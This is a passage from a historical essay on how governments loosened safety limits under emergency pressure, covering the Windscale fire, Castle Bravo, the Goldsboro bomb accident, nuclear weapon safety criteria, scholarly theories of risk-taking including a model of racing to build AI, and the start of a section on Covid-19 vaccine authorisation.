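The two reactors at Windscale, on the coast of north-west England, made plutonium for British bombs. Fans blew air through each "pile" of graphite to cool it, and the air left through a 120-metre chimney. By 1957 the government also wanted to build a hydrogen bomb and test it before an international ban made that impossible. The programme needed tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as well as plutonium. To make it, the operators loaded the piles with cartridges of lithium and magnesium, which burn easily. Engineers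 had already trimmed the aluminium fins that carried heat away from the fuel, because aluminium absorbs neutrons. Both changes raised output but reduced the margin of safety.

Neutrons knock carbon atoms in graphite out of place, and the graphite slowly stores energy as a result. Operators had to release this energy from time to time by heating the pile. They did so on 7 October 1957, and heated the pile again the next day because parts of the graphite had not released their energy. Their instruments were suited to normal running and missed the hottest places, and by 10 October fuel was burning.

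The fire released up to 1,800 trillion Bq of radioactive iodine, according to recent estimates in the review *Airborne Radioiodine*. It collects in the thyroid gland and can cause cancer there, especially in people exposed as children. Half of it decays every eight days, so the exposure ended within a few months, according to *Thyroid cancer incidence in cohorts exposed in childhood to 131I*. Officials tested milk across some 200 square miles and had about a month's production destroyed. After the Trinity test twelve years earlier, the Manhattan Project had not checked what nearby ranchers were drinking. Children's thyroids still received tens of milligrays, and some more than 100, but follow-up to 2020 found no statistically significant rise in thyroid cancer among the most exposed.

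Filters at the top of the chimneys also held back much of the radioactive dust, though iodine vapour got through more easily. John Cockcroft, who directed Britain's atomic research, had insisted on them after construction had begun, and colleagues had mocked them as his folly.

Sir William Penney, the head of Britain's bomb laboratory, led the inquiry from 17 to 25 October. His committee, like the Port Chicago court, was therefore not independent of the people whose demands had shaped the work. The transcript of its evidence runs to 234 pages, according to the University of Cambridge's *The Windscale Incident*. The committee blamed the second heating, which had come too soon and too fast. It is still not settled whether a uranium or a lithium cartridge burst first.

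On 8 November Harold Macmillan, the prime minister, told the Commons that he wanted to give "the fullest possible information", as Hansard (1957) records. He published only a less technical version of the report, which the committee had prepared. The full report stayed secret until January 1988, because Macmillan was trying to restore nuclear cooperation with the United States and feared its effect there.

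Britain's first successful hydrogen bomb test took place on the same day as his statement. The fire had left Pile 1 unusable, and the authorities shut down Pile 2 too, so the accident ended the practice a year before the testing moratorium of 1958 would have removed the deadline. As at Silvertown, the hurry explains some choices far better than others. Trimming the fins and adding the lithium cartridges produced more material for the bomb, but heating the pile more slowly or putting instruments in the right places would have delayed the programme very little.

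### Castle Bravo, 1954

The first American hydrogen device, tested in 1952, used liquid deuterium and was far too bulky for an aircraft to carry. The Soviet Union tested a bomb with some fusion fuel the next year, and the United States wanted a weapon it could deliver. Bravo, the first of the Castle tests at Bikini Atoll, used a solid fuel, lithium deuteride. When a neutron hits lithium-6, the rarer form of lithium, it produces tritium, which fuses readily with deuterium. Only about 40% of the lithium in Bravo was lithium-6, and nearly all the rest was lithium-7.

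On 1 March 1954 the Castle Bravo device exploded with a force of 15 megatons. Nuclear Weapon Archive gives the best guess beforehand as 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, so the yield was nearly twice the 8-megaton upper limit. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives the prediction as 6 to 7 megatons, and Brookings' *Castle Bravo* gives it as 5 to 6.

The usual explanation is that the designers treated lithium-7 as inert. Harold Agnew, a later director of Los Alamos, gave this account, and it also appears in internal Los Alamos documents. In fact, a fast enough neutron can split lithium-7 into tritium, a helium nucleus and another neutron, which can make more tritium. The physicists knew very little about this reaction. A Los Alamos paper that appeared on the day of the test estimated the likelihood of one form of it at about a seventh of the modern value for the whole reaction.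 By July the laboratory had a much better figure.

The claim that lithium-7 reactions caused Bravo's unexpectedly high yield is probably wrong. Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, call it false. They work at Los Alamos, where modern weapons codes show that these reactions added little to the yield. They asked Livermore, the rival laboratory, for an independent check, and its codes gave similar results. Outsiders cannot run these codes, which is a reason for some caution, but neither laboratory had an obvious motive to discard an explanation that made the error look simple. Bates and Chadwick suspect some other deficiency, perhaps in the equations for how materials behave under extreme pressure. They found little documentation of how anyone resolved the discrepancy at the time, and they doubt that the real reason will ever be fully known.

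The new account makes Bravo a better example of argument failure than the old one, which blamed a single missing reaction that a careful reviewer might have spotted. In the new account, the best weapons physicists in the country underestimated Bravo's yield by a factor of about 2.5, settled on a plausible explanation, and repeated it for decades. An error of that size would not have threatened the conclusion of LA-602, which had far wider margins, but at Bravo it had serious consequences for people near Bikini because planners had prepared for a smaller explosion.

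Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and fell on islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Some of the inhabited islands were a little over a hundred miles downwind. After Trinity, Stafford Warren had recommended keeping 150 miles clear. The Navy had moved the people of Rongelap away before two much smaller tests at Bikini in 1946, but in 1954 it did not evacuate them until about two days after the explosion, when they had already taken in the dust. One of the fishing boat's 23 crew members died that September. Nuclear Secrecy Blog calls the test the greatest single radiological disaster in American history.

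The United States therefore did not repeat an evacuation that it had carried out eight years earlier for bombs with less than a five-hundredth of the yield. Atmospheric testing continued. The public outcry contributed to the Limited Test Ban Treaty, but only in 1963, after a moratorium had failed. When the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, the United States assembled a task force and carried out 34 tests in 1962. For the two that used the Navy's operational weapons, Stevens found no evidence of a special safety study. The treaty, unlike the Windscale fire, bound both rivals, so neither could still argue that the other would test in the atmosphere anyway.

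### Bombers on airborne alert

American planners feared that a surprise attack would destroy their bombers on the ground, so the Air Force kept some B-52s in the air around the clock with hydrogen bombs on board, as Arms Control Wonk (2013) describes. The emergency had no deadline and was meant to last as long as the Soviet threat did.

On 24 January 1961 the right wing of one of these aircraft failed over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two bombs separated from the plane as it broke up. Five of the eight crew survived. One bomb came down by parachute with little damage. The other fell free and broke apart. The Air Force dug down 50 feet but never recovered one piece containing uranium, and it then bought the right to prevent others from digging at the site.

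Both bombs were set to "safe", but the break-up started some of the steps that normally lead to an explosion, according to the National Security Archive's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety Issues, 1957-1986* (2014). Parker Jones, who supervised weapon safety at Sandia, reviewed the accident in a memo eight years later. The bomb had four safety mechanisms. One did not work in the air, and the break-up had made two others useless, which left "one simple, dynamo-technology, low-voltage switch". Jones concluded that the bomb "did not possess adequate safety for the airborne-alert role", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (2013). He was not an alarmist, since he wrote the memo partly to correct errors in a popular account, which had overstated the bomb's yield (Nuclear Secrecy Blog).

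The switch, the fourth mechanism, did hold, but this is weaker evidence for the design's safety than it seems, because an incident in 1962 showed that stray current could throw a switch of this kind. Ground crews took four bombs off an aircraft that had been on alert and found the equivalent switch in each one set to "armed". After a long investigation, a Sandia engineer traced the cause to a loose nut in the aircraft's wiring, which had connected an unused heating circuit to the arming line and bypassed the control that was supposed to arm the bombs. An aircraft breaking up could create similar faults in its wiring.

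Sandia had also designed a modification that would have improved the bomb's response to the Goldsboro crash. Kits were on the way for the Air Force to install, but this bomb did not yet have one. After the accident, the military took this type of bomb off deployment until it had made the change. Stevens knew of no procedure, then or later, for checking that safety fixes went into the weapons on time.

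The alert flights continued for seven more years. In January 1966 a B-52 collided with a tanker over Spain and lost its bombs near Palomares, and the Air Force reduced the flights. According to Stevens, the official reason was that costs were rising and the flights mattered less now that missiles on land and in submarines could do the same job. Under the simple rule, Δq had shrunk. On 21 January 1968 another B-52 crashed near Thule in Greenland, and the conventional explosive in its four bombs went off and scattered plutonium over the sea ice. The flights ended altogether only after this second accident, although the missiles had already made them easy to give up.

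### Always and never

A nuclear weapon must always detonate when the president authorises its use and never otherwise, a requirement that Sandia National Laboratories calls "always/never". The two demands conflict because every safety switch is one more part that can fail in a war.

Suppose a bomb has four switches in a row, that an accident closes each of them one time in 1,000, and that each fails to close when needed one time in 1,000. If the switches are independent, an accident sets off the bomb one time in a trillion, and about one bomb in 250 fails in war. But if the accident defeats three of the switches, as it did at Goldsboro, the chance of an explosion rises to one in 1,000. Making sure that one crash can't defeat the switches together therefore helps far more than adding switches of the same kind.

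By the mid-1950s the military was trying to decide how many accidental nuclear explosions it could tolerate. A 1955 Army study compared them with the earthquakes, floods and other disasters that the United States had survived over the previous 50 years, on the reasoning that the country could survive nuclear accidents at a similar rate. The engineer Chauncey Starr used a related method for civilian technologies in 1969. The Armed Forces Special Weapons Project's *Acceptable Premature Probabilities for Nuclear Weapons* (1957) adopted the Army's figures, which Hellman sets out in *Comments on and Analysis of 1957 Sandia Report*. The last column and bottom row below are calculated from the annual rates.

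| Yield of weapon | Tolerated accidental explosions a year, peacetime | Chance of at least one in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Over 10 megatons | 1 in 100,000 | 0.01% |
| 1–10 megatons | 1 in 20,000 | 0.05% |
| 100–1,000 kilotons | 3 in 10,000 | 0.3% |
| 10–100 kilotons | 1 in 500 | 2% |
| 1–10 kilotons | 1 in 125 | 8% |
| 0.1–1 kiloton | 1 in 20 | 39% |
| All weapons | about 1 in 17 | 45% |

Together, these rates allow an almost even chance of an accidental nuclear explosion every decade. The 1957 paper found the last yield range too risky and proposed a stricter figure for it, but the other rows still add up to a 10% chance.

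Hellman, a Stanford professor, thought the calculations careless. If accidents killed as many Americans each year as natural disasters do, about 500, the first row would imply 50 million deaths from a single bomb, which he rightly found ridiculous. But according to the 1957 paper, the wartime rates match the normal disaster rate and the peacetime rates are about a tenth of it. That lowers the implied toll to 5 million, which is high but conceivable for a very large bomb on a city.

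The paper proposed that the wartime rates also apply in peacetime to weapons in "operational storage", including bombs loaded on aircraft, because a country that wants to be able to retaliate "must accept some degree of risk". For a large bomb, the proposed maximum probability of an accidental explosion over its life was 1 in 10 million in ordinary storage and 1 in 50,000, or 200 times as high, when loaded on an aircraft. The command published the paper only to stimulate ideas and did not endorse its conclusions. Still, the paper gave a number for how far an emergency should loosen a limit, which few other officials have done in writing.

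### The 1968 criteria

The criteria that lasted came from Carl Walske, who chaired the committee linking the Defense Department with the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that built the weapons. He set them out in a letter of 14 March 1968, which Ullrich (2017), in *Turning Point*, reproduces. Before a bomb receives its first arming signal, the chance that faulty components set off a nuclear explosion must not exceed:

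- 1 in a billion over the bomb's lifetime, in the normal conditions of storage and use that it should survive in working order;
- 1 in a million for each accident or exposure to abnormal conditions, such as a crash or a fire, in which nobody expects it to stay fully reliable.

After the arming signal, the limit for an explosion that would endanger the aircraft is 1 in 1,000.

Walske wanted to remove an ambiguity in the safety requirements, which typically set the probability of an accidental explosion at 1 in a million without specifying whether this meant per year, per weapon or per accident. If it meant per weapon, the national risk from about 10,000 weapons was 1 in 100, which no politician could defend. Sandia's engineers had meant 1 in a million for each accident. Walske kept their figure for accidents and added a much stricter one for everyday conditions, which reduced the national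 risk to about 1 in 100,000.

He was already discussing this with Sandia in 1967, so the crash at Thule, eight weeks before the letter, cannot have started the work. Nobody had done it in the decade before, although numerical requirements existed. These usually covered parts that failed on their own and expressly excluded human error, and at least one also excluded fire. The 1957 paper included a guess that human error was ten times as likely as component failure to cause an explosion, and noted that little information existed on the subject. The requirements therefore covered the risk that engineers could calculate and left out most of what could go wrong on an airborne alert.

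No one at Sandia was responsible for pressing designers on safety, and Stevens thought this was partly why they underrated the threat of accidents for years. Safety analysts ranked low in the organisation and reviewed weapons after they were finished. In 1965 Tom Brumleve, an engineer at the laboratory's California site, wrote a paper arguing that the safety programme needed reform. A manager withdrew it and told him to support it with specific cases. In 1967 his department manager declined to publish the new version. Jack Howard, a vice president, then sent it to selected reviewers, and in early 1968 he held what Stevens believed was Sandia's first management review of nuclear safety.

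Around 1960 the laboratories fitted warheads with devices that block arming until they sense the motion of a real flight, and in 1962 they withdrew one type of bomb because radio waves might have set off one of its safety components. But they dealt with dangers one at a time, as they found them, and had to weigh each fix against delivery dates.

Walske's letter also said that, as he understood it, the standards would not increase the time or cost of developing weapons. They were introduced as the flights that had most needed them were ending. The standards applied to new designs, and some older bombs that did not meet them stayed on ground alert until 1990.

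Nobody could test a bomb often enough to confirm a probability of 1 in a billion, so the figure is only as reliable as the engineers' account of how a bomb can fail. As worded, it also covers only faults inside the bomb when there are no unexpected signals, so it would not have counted the loose nut of 1962.

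## How scholars have explained and judged emergency risk-taking, 1969 to today

In 1969, Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, applied reasoning similar to that of the 1957 paper on accidental nuclear explosions to civilian technology. Philosophers, psychologists and political scientists then studied emergencies themselves. Some asked why leaders take terrible risks, and others asked when leaders are justified in taking them.

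### Starr's thresholds

Starr (1969), in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*, assumed that accident statistics show how much risk a society accepts for a given benefit. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, quote his three main findings. People accept voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times greater than those others impose on them. They seem to judge other risks against the death rate from disease. The risk they accept rises with about the third power of the benefit, so doubling the benefit makes about eight times the risk acceptable.

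The last finding matters most here, because an emergency raises the benefit of a dangerous technology. Under the simple rule, doubling the benefit justifies only twice the risk, but a public that behaved as Starr thought would soon accept far more.

Otway and Cohen reanalyzed Starr's own data and could not confirm his numbers. Starr had relied partly on a finding that miners' accident rates rose with the third power of their wages. But miners would earn a wage even in a perfectly safe pit, and when Otway and Cohen subtracted basic pay of $2 an hour, the risk rose roughly in proportion to the remainder. For voluntary activities in general, the best fit was a power of 1.8. For imposed risks it was about six, but that curve was fitted to only three points. The two curves cross, so no fixed ratio such as 1,000 separates them. The points were also uncertain, since Starr valued electricity at about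 $1,000 per person a year and another reasonable method gives about $100.

They still thought it mattered whether people have some control over a risk and can avoid it. In most of the wartime cases, the people at risk had no control over it and could not avoid it. At Trinity, the Manhattan Project even reversed Starr's pattern by setting a far higher radiation limit for unsuspecting residents than for its own staff.

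In an article reprinted by Kunreuther (1982) in *Risk*, Starr and his colleague Chris Whipple proposed two limits for regulators. A risk below the death rate from natural hazards would be no cause for concern, and an imposed risk above the average death rate from disease would be unacceptable. Between these limits, whether a risk was acceptable would depend on its benefit. The limits are much less useful for an untried bomb than for a technology with a long accident record, because nobody knows the bomb's death rate.

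Starr and Whipple doubted, as Kent later did, that expected deaths adequately measure the harm of a catastrophe. They cited Wilson's comparison between small accidents that kill about 4 billion people over 2,000 years, which society survives, and a single accident that kills 4 billion, from which it would not recover.

They also suggested that people overestimate small probabilities but treat those below a certain point as zero. Two people can therefore disagree completely about the same tiny risk, which fairly describes how Fermi and Bridgman differed over igniting the atmosphere.

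Starr made his remark about military bodies in a 1976 article. Khlaaf and Myers West discuss the article in arguing that talk of an arms race has lowered safety thresholds for AI. Starr distinguished two ways of valuing harm. On an individual scale, a year's disability for one person is worse than a day's disability for each of 365 people. On a societal scale the two are equal, because only the total counts. Starr thought that military organisations and autocratic governments rely too heavily on the societal scale, while democracies use both. He also thought that in a democracy the expert's job ends with estimating the risk. Compton went well beyond that role when he approved a reactor in Chicago without telling the mayor.

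The military half of the remark fits the earlier cases well. The 1957 paper derived its tolerable rates from total losses and did not consider who would bear them. The half about autocracy is harder to establish. It fits the contrast between Mayak, which poured waste into a river that villagers drank from, and Windscale, where British officials destroyed contaminated milk after the fire. But Alvin Weinberg, a former director of Oak Ridge, compared Soviet and American safety standards in an essay that Kunreuther included in the same volume, and found neither system clearly more careful. Soviet limits on microwave exposure were much stricter than American ones, but Soviet reactors long lacked the containment buildings that American reactors had from the beginning.

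### Supreme emergency

Walzer (1977), in *Just and Unjust Wars*, argued that a government may break the rule against attacking civilians only in a "supreme emergency", a phrase he took from Winston Churchill. The danger must be both imminent and of the gravest kind, such as the enslavement or massacre of a people. Under this test, a government may not attack civilians to avoid an ordinary defeat, even an imminent one, or to stop a monstrous enemy who is still far from winning.

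Walzer thought Britain met both conditions when it stood almost alone against Nazi Germany and had only its bombers to strike back with, but that it kept bombing German cities long after the emergency had passed. He rejected the case for bombing Hiroshima because Japan in 1945 did not pose a danger of that kind. In his view, leaders who break the rule in a true supreme emergency are still guilty, even though they were right to act.

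Few of the earlier cases pass this test. Imperial Germany threatened Britain with defeat in 1915, but not extermination. The American army ordered its first yellow fever vaccinations ten months before the United States entered the war. The Chicago reactor is the strongest case, since in 1942 the scientists feared a Nazi atomic bomb and could not know how little progress the Germans had made. Germany had surrendered by the time of the Trinity test.

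The bombers on airborne alert are the hardest to classify. A nuclear attack would have been as grave as anything Walzer had in mind, but no particular attack was imminent. He wrote that nuclear weapons had made supreme emergency a permanent condition, and he reluctantly accepted deterrence for that reason. If the emergency is permanent, the requirement of imminence rules out little. An official could have used this reasoning to defend the flights in any year of the Cold War, even after missiles had replaced them.

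There are several objections to the argument. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who opposed Oxford's honorary degree for President Truman in 1956, held that deliberately killing innocent people is murder whatever the stakes. Coady (2004), in *Terrorism, Morality, and Supreme Emergency*, objected that Walzer favours states. If a government may kill civilians to save its people, it is hard to see why a stateless group facing destruction may not. Coady preferred to drop the exemption. A consequentialist, by contrast, will ask why the numbers should matter only in the worst cases.

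A more practical worry is that frightened leaders decide for themselves whether the test is met. Walzer's defenders can reply that such leaders will break rules anyway, and that a demanding test at least gives other people a standard to hold them to. This reply is reasonable if other people see the evidence, but almost nobody else saw it at Chicago and Los Alamos.

Walzer's exemption is for deliberate killing, so it fits a technical accident only loosely. His separate rule for harm that soldiers foresee but do not intend requires them to try to reduce it, even at some sacrifice to themselves. This rule is more useful for judging the earlier cases because it applies even without a supreme emergency. With little sacrifice, Brunner Mond could have moved finished TNT out of the Silvertown building, and Groves could have warned the ranchers near Trinity.

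The argument probably does not cover neutrals, because it rests on what leaders owe their own community, and a neutral population is outside it. Churchill used the phrase in December 1939 to argue for mining the waters of neutral Norway. A neutral country might accept some risk to stop an enemy that would attack it next, but then its own interests justify the risk, and someone should ask whether it accepts.

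Future people are a harder problem. In a later essay, *Emergency Ethics*, Walzer drew on Edmund Burke's idea of a contract between the living, the dead and those not yet born to explain why a community's survival matters so much. That idea is a reason to run great risks to save a people from destruction, but also to refuse any real risk of human extinction, which would destroy that community along with every other. Compton's reported view that Nazi slavery was better than the chance of ending mankind is consistent with refusing such a risk.

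### Prospect theory

In *Prospect Theory* (1979), Kahneman and Tversky asked students and university staff to choose between a certain gain of 3,000 Israeli pounds and an 80% chance of winning 4,000, and most (80%) took the certain gain. When they asked others to choose between a certain loss of 3,000 and an 80% chance of losing 4,000, 92% took the gamble, although its average loss was larger, at 3,200. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually their current position, and many will take a bad bet to avoid a sure loss.

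A leader who made decisions about lives in the same way would prefer an 80% chance of 4 million deaths to a defeat certain to kill 3 million people. That choice would kill 200,000 more people on average, and the simple rule would reject it.

But in the same paper, Kahneman and Tversky found the opposite pattern for very unlikely losses. 83% preferred a certain loss of 5 pounds to a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 5,000, as people do when they buy insurance. Kahneman and Tversky thought people give small probabilities too much weight unless they ignore them altogether. Catastrophic technical risks usually have small probabilities. Prospect theory therefore predicts that a leader facing defeat will run a 1-in-1,000 risk of catastrophe too readily if the risk seems negligible, but may be too cautious if it seems real. Describing the risk as "negligible" could affect the decision more than the probability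 itself.

McDermott's *Risk-Taking in International Politics* (1998) applied the theory to American presidents. By April 1980, Iran had held American hostages for more than five months and Jimmy Carter's popularity was falling. He approved a dangerous rescue mission, which failed and killed eight servicemen. McDermott argued that Carter saw himself as losing and was trying to get back to where he had been. She saw Dwight Eisenhower, who was cautious during the Suez crisis of 1956, as acting from a position of gain.

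Such claims are difficult to test because a historian has to work out what the leader took as the reference point. A researcher who knows that the leader gambled will be tempted to conclude that the leader felt he was losing. Levy (1997) raised this problem in *Prospect Theory, Rational Choice, and International Relations*, and also doubted how far laboratory choices about money carry over to foreign policy. The laboratory results themselves are fairly solid. In *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, Ruggeri and colleagues (2020) repeated the 1979 questions with about 4,000 people in 19 countries and found the same main patterns, though some were weaker.

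Committees made many of the decisions in the earlier cases. Kerr, MacCoun and Kramer (1996), in *Bias in Judgment*, reviewed comparisons of individuals and groups and found that groups are sometimes more biased and sometimes less, depending on the task and on how the group reaches its decision. A committee may correct a mistake that most of its members share if a dissenter has good evidence, but it may make the mistake worse if all its members fear the same defeat.

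The Chicago reactor and the early Soviet bomb programme fit the theory reasonably well, since the people in charge believed they were behind. Los Alamos in 1946 does not fit, because Slotin took out the spacers even though the war was won and the laboratory had been a spectacular success. At Port Chicago nobody seems to have faced a choice between a sure loss and a gamble, because loading became unsafe gradually, over many shifts.

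### Gambling for resurrection

A leader may also take a bad bet without misjudging anything. Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, modelled a leader whose public will remove him if a war goes badly. The public often can't tell whether bad luck or bad leadership caused a defeat, so it judges by the result. A leader who expects to lose office anyway has little reason to settle for a small defeat.

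Suppose a government can make peace now and accept a moderate defeat in which 100,000 more people die. It can instead use a dangerous new weapon that has a 10% chance of bringing victory, with 50,000 deaths, and a 90% chance of causing a disaster that kills 1 million people.

| Choice | Expected deaths | Leader's chance of staying in office |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the moderate defeat | 100,000 | 0% |
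| Use the weapon | 905,000 | 10% |

The country should make peace, but a leader who cares only about office should use the weapon unless a moderate defeat would leave him with a better than 10% chance of surviving politically. The problem is therefore worst when small and large defeats bring the same punishment. Goemans (2000), in *War and Punishment*, argued that Germany's leaders in the First World War were in that position. They expected to lose power after even a modest defeat, and they chose high-risk strategies such as unrestricted submarine warfare.

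Carter's rescue mission also fits the theory of gambling for resurrection, since he faced an election in November 1980, so it is hard to tell the two theories apart from this case alone. Prospect theory applies to anyone who feels they are losing, while gambling for resurrection applies only to people whose own position depends on the result. If ministers about to retire gamble as much as ministers seeking re-election, prospect theory is the better explanation.

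Clear examples of gambling for resurrection are hard to find among the munitions works, reactors and bomb tests. Moulton, Fermi and the planners at Trinity did not depend on a single result to keep their positions. The managers of Mayak are the closest match, though at a lower level. They answered to Lavrenty Beria, Stalin's former secret police chief, who was far more likely to punish them for a late bomb than for an overexposed worker. The theory also applies only if the leader's own losses are limited. A politician can lose office only once, however many people die. But if the atmosphere caught fire he would die too, so he would have no special reason to risk extinction unless he expected the enemy to execute him.

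### A race to build AI

In the theories covered so far, one decision-maker chooses how much risk to run. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI, though the model could apply to other technologies with a large prize for finishing first.

Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ. It then chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. The team with the highest score, c − s, wins, and its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Capability mostly decides the race when µ is large, but a team can win by taking fewer precautions when µ is small.

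A team gets 1 if it builds a working AI, 1 − e if another team does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the enmity between the teams, from 0 to 1. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. In terms of the simple rule, e is the loss from defeat as a fraction of the loss from catastrophe.

Take two teams that know nothing about either side's capability, including their own. In equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing its own choice, both pick the same s. Suppose one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε:

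- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than letting the rival win, so it gains ε × s × e/µ.
- It would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases a disaster is now more likely by ε. This costs it ε/2.

The two are equal when s = µ/(2e), or s = 1 if that formula gives more than 1. With µ = 1 and e = 1, both teams choose s = 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%.

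Each team can expect a payoff of 0.25 in this equilibrium. If both chose complete safety, each could expect 0.5. But either team could then raise its own payoff to 0.544 by cutting its safety to 0.8, so the arrangement would collapse without enforcement. If only one team chose complete safety while the other stayed at 0.5, the overall risk would fall only from 50% to about 44%, because the less careful team would usually win.

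The result also depends on what the teams know. If each team knows its own capability but not its rival's, it chooses s = c/(1 + e) up to a maximum of 1, so weaker teams take more risks. If every team's capability is known to all, the stronger team wins and chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by e. With a lead of 0.2 and e of 0.5, it chooses 0.4. The second team could then win only by cutting its own safety below 0.2. Winning that way is worth at most 0.2 to the second team, and letting the leader win is also worth 0.2 (0.4 × 0.5). If the leader chose a higher safety level, the second team would have a reason to overtake it.

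The table gives the chance of disaster in four cases, calculated from the model's formulas.

| Case | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everybody knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, µ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, µ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, µ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, µ = 1, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Lower enmity (e) always reduces the risk. A larger µ also reduces it, because cutting corners then gains less. More teams usually increase the risk, but they can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. With e = 0.5 and µ = 4, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

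Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that, on average, information makes the race more dangerous. But with two teams and µ = e = 1, a leader that knows its lead is greater than 0.5 chooses more safety than it would if it did not know, and leads this large occur in a quarter of races. The Manhattan Project probably had such a lead. Had its leaders known in 1942 how far behind the Germans were, they would have had less reason to put a reactor in Chicago.

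For two teams that know only their own capability, with µ = 1, the formula still gives a risk of about 33% when enmity is close to zero. A team that slowed down for safety would lose the race to a weaker rival taking even fewer precautions. So teams can race dangerously without caring much who wins, as long as each believes it is the more responsible one. AI companies make a similar argument when they appeal to marginal risk.

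The model is highly simplified, with one race, one moment of choice, and no payoffs for anyone outside the race. It resembles the hydrogen bomb contest of the early 1950s, in which two hostile rivals could detect each other's tests. Other cases resemble it less. The Soviet Union built its first atomic bomb after the Americans had already won that race, and Britain in 1957 was trying to finish its hydrogen bomb before a test ban. Silvertown and the yellow fever vaccine involved no race to be first.

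### When safety research or a lead makes things worse

Later models let states decide when to deploy a technology. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews one by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), which combines the fears of an arms race with the uncertainty of a patent race. They found that closely matched rivals are especially dangerous, as in the earlier model, and that spending on safety can increase the risk because it encourages a state to deploy a less mature system sooner.

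Suppose a state will deploy a system only if the chance of disaster is below 5%. The chance is now 20%, so the state waits. Then a safety advance cuts the chance to 4%, and the state deploys. The risk it runs this year has risen from zero to 4%. The advance may still be worth having, since it protects people if a rival was about to deploy anyway.

A longer lead gives the leader in a race time for safety checks, but better safety methods may tempt it to use that time for something else. Its lead may also be shorter than it thinks. According to Hatz, Toby Ord argued in 2022 that secrets would leak from a modern AI project at about the rate they leaked from the Manhattan Project, so rivals would stay close behind even with security as strict as at Los Alamos. Ord concluded that nobody should put off safety work until just before the technology arrives.

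Armstrong and colleagues suggested that teams should sometimes keep what they know secret, but admitted that secrecy could also make it harder to build trust and reach agreements. Hatz reports that Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) drew a similar lesson from the failure of early plans for international control of atomic energy.

Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), whose proposal Hatz also describes, suggest that states could deter each other from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to attack the computing infrastructure it needs. In the race model's terms, the second-place team could then stop the leader without overtaking it. This threat might make the leader more careful, if care reassured its rival. It might also make the leader hurry and hide its project, which would make the project harder for others to check. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether rivals can verify what each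 other is doing, and there is little evidence on that for AI.

### Explanation and justification

Starr's method makes it easy to move from the risks people have tolerated to the risks they ought to tolerate. But people who lived near a dangerous works may have had nowhere else to go, or may not have known about the danger. Weinberg wrote that setting a safety standard is ultimately a political act, however well scientists have measured the risk.

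Prospect theory explains why an honest leader might accept a bad bet, but it does not justify the bet to the people who would die if it failed, or show that the bet was wrong. The scientists in Chicago may have overestimated their risk of losing the race and still have been right to build the reactor, because Fermi's measurements showed that the danger was small. Gambling for resurrection does count against a decision, because if a leader ran a risk only because it might save his job, nobody else had a reason to run it.

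Blame is harder to assign in the race model, because every team in it behaves sensibly. A team that cuts corners can truthfully say that stopping alone would have changed little. In the two-team example, that would be a fair defence of its safety level, but not of its failure to seek an agreement that would have left both teams better off. The defence also depends on having a real rival, which the American bomb project no longer had after Germany surrendered.

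Lord Moulton justified the risk by claiming that there was no other way to purify enough TNT in time, and people can check that claim against the dates on which other plants opened. If he had said instead that any official who was short of shells would have done the same, he might well have been right, but no one could have expected the families living beside the works to accept that as a reason.

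## Covid-19 vaccines, 2020–2021: how different states relaxed their rules

In 2020 several governments faced Covid-19 at the same time and set different conditions for using a new vaccine. China and Russia began vaccinating people outside trials after testing on a few hundred volunteers or fewer, while Britain and the United States waited for results from tens of thousands. Comparing these governments is more informative than the usual comparison for wartime decisions, which is only with what the same government did in quieter years.

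### The ordinary path and the emergency one

A vaccine normally takes about ten years or longer to develop, according to the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Phase 1 trials test its safety, usually in fewer than 100 healthy volunteers. Phase 2 trials involve dozens to hundreds of people, and phase 3 trials hundreds to thousands, usually with a comparison group that receives a placebo. The maker then applies for a licence and has to show that the vaccine is safe and effective.

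Since 2004, US law has offered a second route, the emergency use authorisation (EUA). The secretary of health, defense or homeland security must first determine that there is an emergency, and the health secretary must then declare that it justifies using unapproved products. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then decides on each product. *FDA Emergency Use Authorization* (2021), a short history from the Food and Drug Law Institute, sets out the main tests. It must be reasonable to believe that the product "may be effective", its known and potential benefits must outweigh its known and potential risks, and there must be no adequate approved alternative. The FDA can withdraw an authorisation if the product no longer meets the tests. Recipients must be told that they may refuse, although the president can waive this right for troops. The Pentagon made Covid-19 vaccination compulsory only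 in August 2021, the day after the first vaccine received a full licence.

The standard for emergency authorisation, that a product "may be effective", is low. By 8 March 2021 the FDA had issued more than 400 Covid-19 authorisations, for products from ventilators to antibody tests, on evidence of very uneven quality (Parasidis, Berman and Zettler, 2021). On 28 March 2020 it authorised hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that President Trump had promoted on the basis of a French study with 36 patients. It revoked the authorisation on 15 June because the drug did not work against Covid-19 and might be dangerous. The FDA had therefore already used this standard to authorise a treatment with almost no good evidence behind it when the vaccine makers began their large trials.

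### The October 2020 guidance

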